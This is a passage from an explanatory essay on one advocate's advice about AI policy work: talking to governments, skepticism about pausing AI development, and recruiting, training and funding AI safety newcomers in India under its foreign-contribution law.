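Podar has also given advice on how to talk to governments, mostly in undated quick takes. After working with organizations outside EA, Podar concluded that many people in AI policy see existential risk as a fringe and radical concern, including people who ought to be allies. Podar recommends that advocates give more weight to present harms, because this gets them a hearing and makes it easier to work with other groups. Podar also recommends making more use of human rights, because governments already accept them as a norm, and gives the example of the UN human rights chief's 2021 call for a moratorium on the sale and use of AI systems until there were adequate safeguards. The actual call covered only systems that pose a serious risk to human rights.

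Podar doesn't discuss a drawback of this approach. Officials who agree to meet advocates about welfare algorithms may not want to discuss anything else.

Podar also advises asking governments for small steps, such as monitoring risks before considering audits. A sweeping change usually needs a precedent of similar size. One commenter called ignoring this perhaps the most common mistake in the area, and compared a small change to repapering one wall and a sweeping one to tearing a house down to its foundations. Still, Podar's steps lead toward audits, and according to another quick take, nobody has a good answer to what should happen after an audit finds something wrong with a model.

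Podar also worries about vague language. Podar writes that civil society groups need to know what they mean by "explainable" and "algorithmic transparency", because if they don't deal with the technical questions, someone else will "safety wash the concerns away" by making a policy look safe when it isn't. When governments agree only that AI should be "safe, trustworthy, and human-centric", every regulator can supply its own definition. A bill may advance with its risk levels undefined, which leaves companies room to shape them later. Podar calls this confusing movement with progress. Podar was also concerned that technical working groups usually start only after politicians have set the goals, but seems to have softened on this, later adding that "there is a balance".

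The warning against a "National Youth Council" without a mandate follows from a broader rule that recommendations should build on the status quo or change it. Podar's own work doesn't always follow this rule. For example, the Global South report proposed a new working group and a new task force without saying who would have to act on their findings.

### Doubts about a pause

Podar is skeptical of proposals to pause AI development. The main source is a comment Podar wrote on someone else's post after skimming it. The comment is undated but probably from around 2024, since it mentions a "recent" report by the UN's AI advisory body, which published an interim report in December 2023 and a final one in September 2024.

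A pause would require countries to trust that the others had really stopped, and Podar considers the current means of checking rather weak. It is also unclear how a pause would end. Podar isn't sure that alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend, has a well-defined endpoint, and he sees no definition of acceptable behavior that all sides share. So anyone who proposes a pause should say what would allow work to resume. This is a fair demand, since a pause without such conditions could collapse early or last indefinitely. Weak verification is less of an objection to a pause in principle, because it is also a reason to build better verification.

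Podar also expects politicians to resist a pause because it would anger the technology lobby, worry other industries and, in the US, look like big government. Politicians have many other problems and would need a good reason, perhaps a trigger event, to take such an extreme step. Proposing a pause might also make a party look weak and make the technology seem more important. Podar gives little weight to surveys in which Americans support a pause, because the framing of a question can bias the answers and respondents give up nothing by agreeing.

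Finally, a pause would hurt the countries that stand to gain most from AI, or think they do, and Podar says these tend to be in the Global South. Advocates would have to account for what people lose when more capable systems arrive later, which depends on how the pause is designed. A pause on training more powerful models would leave existing ones available, so a clinic in Lesotho could keep using them. But this may not reassure governments that expect AI to make their countries richer, and a global pause would need many of them to agree.

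## Recruiting and training newcomers in India

Podar does not seem to have published a full post about field-building in India. Podar's opinions on careers appear in quick takes (short informal posts on the EA Forum) and in comments on other people's posts. Most are a few sentences long, undated, and about effective altruism or AI safety in general. One makes a claim about cultures in the Global South, but none found so far is specifically about India.

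The most useful Indian evidence for comparison comes from the team that ran the country's EAGx conferences, regional gatherings of the EA movement, in 2023 and 2025. Its members also spent a year building the community full time and held more than 300 one-to-one conversations, mostly with people aged 18 to 35. They say some of their conclusions may be wrong. The conclusions rest on organizers' observations, not a controlled study, and people who agree to talk to an EA organizer are hardly typical of young Indians.

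### First contact

According to the conference organizers, people usually find EA on their own through its ideas, get excited by the creative freedom, and stay because of the other people. Podar thinks "way too many people optimize for impact in the early rungs" because the movement talks to them so much about impact, when hardly anyone will read their new fellowship paper. Podar instead spent about nine months "optimizing for fun" and found that this kept up the motivation to continue. Podar advised another newcomer to work on whatever was exciting, which might be a local or regional issue.

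A comment from a second, little-used account in Podar's name similarly argues that beginners, especially those without much credibility, should put some effort into doing good before they try to do it as effectively as possible. It adds that excited newcomers often want to get into EA or get things out of it, and overlook its use as a support system and a place to develop their values.

Podar's advice to "do what excites you" seems right about motivation. A first policy paper rarely changes a policy, so a student who judges it by its impact will probably be disappointed, and may leave before getting good at anything. But the advice is easier to follow for someone who doesn't need an income soon, and Podar says it may not suit everyone.

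By early 2026 newcomers could also meet people in the field at events. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, listed 107 registrations for its *AI Safety and Governance Virtual Event*, an evening of short talks and networking on Zoom on 4 February. Two weeks later, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, volunteers held an AI safety mixer and paid for it themselves. About 80 people registered and the organizers put another 15 to 20 on a waiting list for lack of space, but only 30 to 40 came.

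The mixer's organizers found a larger community than they had expected, but many of its members didn't know about each other. They also noticed that the gender balance was worse than at the summit, and couldn't explain why. They concluded that India needs more frequent, better organized meetings.

*Field Notes from India #1*, an EA Forum post from after the summit, takes nearly the opposite view. It complains that every week someone proposes another retreat, roundtable or "conclave", usually for the same small community, and that almost none of the proposals explain how the work will continue after the event. It argues that young communities propose too many gatherings because these are easy to organize and feel like progress, and that they neglect operational work as a result.

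Both could be right, since a first meeting between people who have never heard of each other is worth much more than their tenth. The conference organizers estimate that someone has to talk to about 150 people to find a good co-founder, and that events are the fastest way to do it. Events can also introduce newcomers to mentors, but the organizers report that people in India want mentoring, career guidance and long-term roles more than one-off events.

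### Deciding whether to apply

The next step is to apply for something, and Podar thinks many able people never do. Podar wrote of wishing someone had said so earlier, because Podar would have applied much sooner instead of "saving my chance". Podar gives several reasons why people don't apply. Talented people often feel they don't have the right qualifications. EA tends to attract people who have met every requirement so far and expect to keep doing so, but even the experts in AI governance are unsure of a lot. Podar also says that cultures, particularly in the Global South, punish people for being uncertain, let alone for putting a number on their uncertainty.

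If that last claim is true, it matters a lot, because people in EA like to attach probabilities to their beliefs. A student who has learned never to say "I don't know" in front of a teacher might be uncomfortable writing "I'm 60% sure" on an application.

The conference organizers support the part about self-doubt, having found that some people wanted to take part but were stopped by impostor syndrome and not knowing what difference they could make. But the organizers worked in only one country, so they can't say whether Indians doubt themselves more than Germans do. Podar gives no example of the cultural claim, which covers the Global South, where most of the world's people live.

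A week-long AI alignment retreat in the hill town of Ooty in June 2025 offers a little evidence on the other side. In one session, participants put probabilities on claims, revised them as evidence came in, and compared their Brier scores, which measure how far forecasts were from what happened. The organizers thought this session stood out among the week's sessions. So some people in India take readily to this kind of reasoning when the people around them reward it. But the organizers had picked the participants partly for their enthusiasm, so the retreat can't show how common such people are.

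People who hire for EA organizations disagree about how strongly to encourage applicants. In one EA Forum discussion, a commenter was tempted to tell unsure candidates not to bother, since applications would quickly fill the inbox, but wouldn't do so because people are bad at judging their own fit, and women and people from ethnic minorities seem more likely to rule themselves out. Another was uneasy about having encouraged people without considering their chances or the burden of applying, and suspected that "apply even if you're unsure" is partly an easy way for organizations to feel anti-elitist. Under a post called *rethinking application feedback*, a job-seeker argued that attracting many applicants and screening them strictly mostly benefits employers, while candidates spend months applying and get little feedback. The job-seeker was in the middle of an unsuccessful round of applications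 at the time and acknowledged that frustration might color this view.

Podar's advice is good when applying takes little effort and the odds are decent. The Ooty retreat had 25 applications for 15 places, so anyone who stayed away to save their chance misjudged the odds. The advice applies less well to a job with hundreds of applicants and several unpaid tests. Organizers could help both timid and overconfident people by publishing how many applied, how many got in, and what the successful applicants had done before.

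### Training

The conference organizers describe a "perceived surplus of technical talent" in India, but say that people miss opportunities because they lack research training. If the organizers are right, many newcomers can already program and mainly need to practice research under someone experienced.

AI Safety India, a new initiative, announced a course for this kind of newcomer in April 2025. Applicants needed no background in AI safety, though some Python would help with the final project. They had to commit six to ten hours a week, and more toward the end. The course covered alignment, risk models, governance and an introduction to technical topics such as interpretability (working out what happens inside a model). It ended with a supervised project, which was probably the most valuable part, since the conference organizers say people lack supervised research.

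The course was due to start on 1 June 2025, but no figures have been found for how many people enrolled, finished or went on to work in the field. Founder Raj's next listed EA Forum post came a year after the announcement and was about the dairy industry.

The Ooty retreat was shorter and less structured. Each organizer interviewed every applicant separately by video call to reduce bias. Participants paid about $35 each, including three meals a day, and spent the week on talks, debates, coding sessions, meditation and hikes. They built a timer that showed people how long they had been talking, and an AI-run game in which players respond to misinformation during an election.

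In a mid-week survey, participants said the retreat was highly useful compared with what they would otherwise have been doing. The organizers published no survey scores or later follow-up, but they were unusually frank about what went wrong. Beginners and experts attended the same sessions, so basic explanations slowed the experts down and beginners struggled to follow the more advanced discussions. Some participants felt unprepared and wanted fewer descriptions of doom and more things they could do. The organizers were also too busy to take part properly.

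The course avoided the problem of mixed levels by starting from the basics, though its students would meet fewer experienced people. The conference organizers recommend about 70% experienced people and 30% newcomers, to keep the standard of thinking high. Judging by Ooty, a good ratio isn't enough if everyone has to sit through the same talk. The organizers there proposed parallel tracks or a buddy system.

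More intensive training usually means going abroad. After a conference in Singapore, one forum commenter wrote that visa problems had kept many people there from getting mentoring. The commenter saw a big opportunity for an Indian version of MATS, a program that pairs trainees with senior AI safety researchers. Another replied that Impact Academy, a training organization, had done something similar before switching to a global fellowship, and wondered whether a country with generous visa rules might be a better location. Such a country would suit an international program, but Indian students wouldn't need visas to attend one in Bangalore.

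Newcomers also have to learn to show their work. Podar wrote that reading long, polished policy reports early on had set the bar so high that writing short pieces became difficult. *Field notes from India #2* (padmasambhava, 2026) describes the opposite problem in some would-be field-builders, who use language models to write strategy documents that seem to show better judgment than their authors have. A polished plan is therefore no longer evidence that its author thought hard, though it used to be some evidence. These newcomers then try out badly reasoned tactics, which leave the experienced people they meet confused or concerned. The post urges them to join an established team first and run small pilots before writing a strategy.

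### Finding paid work

Podar has written that the movement does "a terrible job" of communicating how hard it may be to get a job in AI safety. Podar adds that it leads people to rely too much on EA's own resources, which is unfair to them and gives them unrealistic expectations.

One commenter agreed that jobs were scarce but expected this to change fast as money arrived and new organizations started. The commenter also saw little risk, because machine learning skills are useful elsewhere in the industry. Another commenter predicted that organizations would grow slowly and painfully however much funding they had. Neither prediction is very encouraging for applicants in India, because a new organization in London helps them only if it hires remotely or can get them a visa.

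The optimistic commenter conceded that skills in policy, governance and field-building transfer less well. This matters for people who follow Podar's path, because an engineer in Bangalore who fails to get a safety job can probably find another engineering job, while a policy fellow has fewer alternatives.

The same commenter suggested being slower to recommend AI safety to people at risk of financial hardship, because career guides seem to assume that readers can spend months unemployed. The conference organizers say that many people in India expect to support retired parents or younger siblings. They describe people leaving, even though they still care, after months without visible progress or outside recognition while friends in conventional jobs move ahead. They advise anyone who wants to do something unconventional, such as professional community building, to have enough money for two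 years. Few people with family duties have that much, so the advice probably favors those from well-off families, however open the events are.

The organizers agree with Podar about honesty. They don't mind if people drop out because the career is uncertain, as long as those people knew this at the start. Finding out halfway through damages trust, and the damage is hard to repair.

Podar's remedy is to look for opportunities outside the effective altruism (EA) movement. Podar thinks people collect EA credentials to impress grantmakers, who would probably prefer them to look elsewhere because that brings the movement's concerns to new people. A commenter on the post about jobs argued that EA should publish a guide to useful courses outside the movement, because applicants for AI safety jobs outside EA compete with people who have much wider experience. Podar seems to have looked outside EA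 too, since neither the Center for AI and Digital Policy nor the Millennium Project is an EA organization.

But Podar is guessing about what grantmakers want. The conference organizers say that funders need to see examples of people they are excited by, and that Indians sometimes have to make an extra effort to explain their context. A funder in California may know what a place on a well-known EA fellowship means but not know how to judge two years at an Indian think tank. Outside experience is probably better for learning the work, but the credential can still be worth having when the funder is far away.

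Some paid opportunities exist in India. Prasad coordinates alignment field-building there under a program of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organizations. On Manifund, a site where donors fund charitable projects, the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave $15,000 for an alignment residency in India whose organizers had raised nothing in the previous year. The organizers worried that the money might not cover all the fellows. Both projects aim to recruit or train more people, who will also need jobs.

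### Foreign grants and Indian law

Indians who apply for funding from abroad may also face longer reviews. In *Additional Scrutiny for Indian Applicants*, an EA Forum user asked why the application form for EA Funds, a set of grantmaking funds, warned people in India and China of longer reviews for legal and administrative reasons. Commenters suspected that the cause was India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, or FCRA, and one said that another program, Atlas, had closed its India fund for similar reasons. Nobody from EA Funds confirmed the cause in the thread.

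Indian law hinders foreign grants to groups much more than to students. *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (2010), in India Code's official copy updated to July 2026, restricts foreign donations to any "person", which includes an individual. But it lets even people in barred categories, such as judges and election candidates, accept foreign pay or "any scholarship, stipend or any payment of like nature". The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) on FCRA* (2022) concludes that individuals in general can accept money for these purposes without permission. So a student can take a stipend from a foreign fellowship.

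Accepting foreign money is harder for a person or group that wants to run a program. They need either registration or prior permission, which covers a specific sum from a specific donor for a specific project. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act* (2026), an official guide, only organizations that have operated for at least three years can register. They can spend no more than 20% of the foreign money on administration. A new student group would therefore have to seek prior permission, and to do that it must first be a legal entity.

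Since 2020 the Act has barred registered recipients from transferring foreign contributions to anyone else, so an established charity cannot take foreign money and share it with small groups.

An individual research grant might count as a payment like a stipend, but it looks more like a program if the researcher uses it to run workshops. That uncertainty could explain a longer review. The Manifund grant shows that a donor can be willing to pay for work in India, but not how the money got there or how long it took.

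The Indian government says its foreign funding law is about disclosure and doesn't forbid research grants. The Press Information Bureau's *FCRA* (2026) lists scientific research and vocational training among the permitted activities, but its examples don't include policy advocacy. Rules in force since June 2026 require registered groups to name their exact purposes and the states where they work. ICNL (2026) warns foreign donors that they can legally fund only activities on a schedule of 105, and only in the places a group has declared. A safety course could perhaps be registered as education, but a group like Encode India would have more trouble describing its work.

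Another bill would let a new authority take over assets bought with foreign money when an organization loses its registration. Parliament sent it to a 31-member committee in August (The Pioneer, *Rajya Sabha sends FCRA bill to joint parliamentary panel*, 2026). In early December, Kumari's *क्या है FCRA बिल?* (2026) described talk of bringing it forward in the winter session.

### Impact, independence and missing numbers

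Podar and the conference organizers agree that capable people hold back and that newcomers deserve the truth about jobs. They differ in emphasis on impact. Podar wants beginners to worry less about it, while the organizers want anyone who spends donated money to measure it. These views are compatible if beginners have fun and organizers measure impact.

The organizers give the example benchmark of a 250-person event that costs $100,000 and helps ten people move into EA work, or $10,000 per person. The Ooty participants paid about $525 in total. If that covered the costs, one career change in every nineteen such retreats would match the benchmark, leaving aside the organizers' unpaid time. Someone would have to follow up with participants to find out whether any changed careers as a result.

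They also differ on how much newcomers should do alone. Podar tells people to follow their interests and apply sooner. The conference organizers want someone senior to trust newcomers early with a small project that gives quick feedback, and padmasambhava wants them to join an experienced team. For most newcomers in India, the supervised route is probably better, because it teaches research and gives a distant funder someone to ask about them. But it requires enough senior people with time to spare, and the organizers already want those people to be more proactive.

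Nobody seems to have measured how many capable Indians never apply, whether fear of admitting uncertainty stops them, or whether EA credentials help or hurt Indian applicants with funders. It is also unknown how many people from the course or the retreat now work in AI safety. This last question would be the easiest to answer, since the retreat had only 15 participants and the organizers could ask them.
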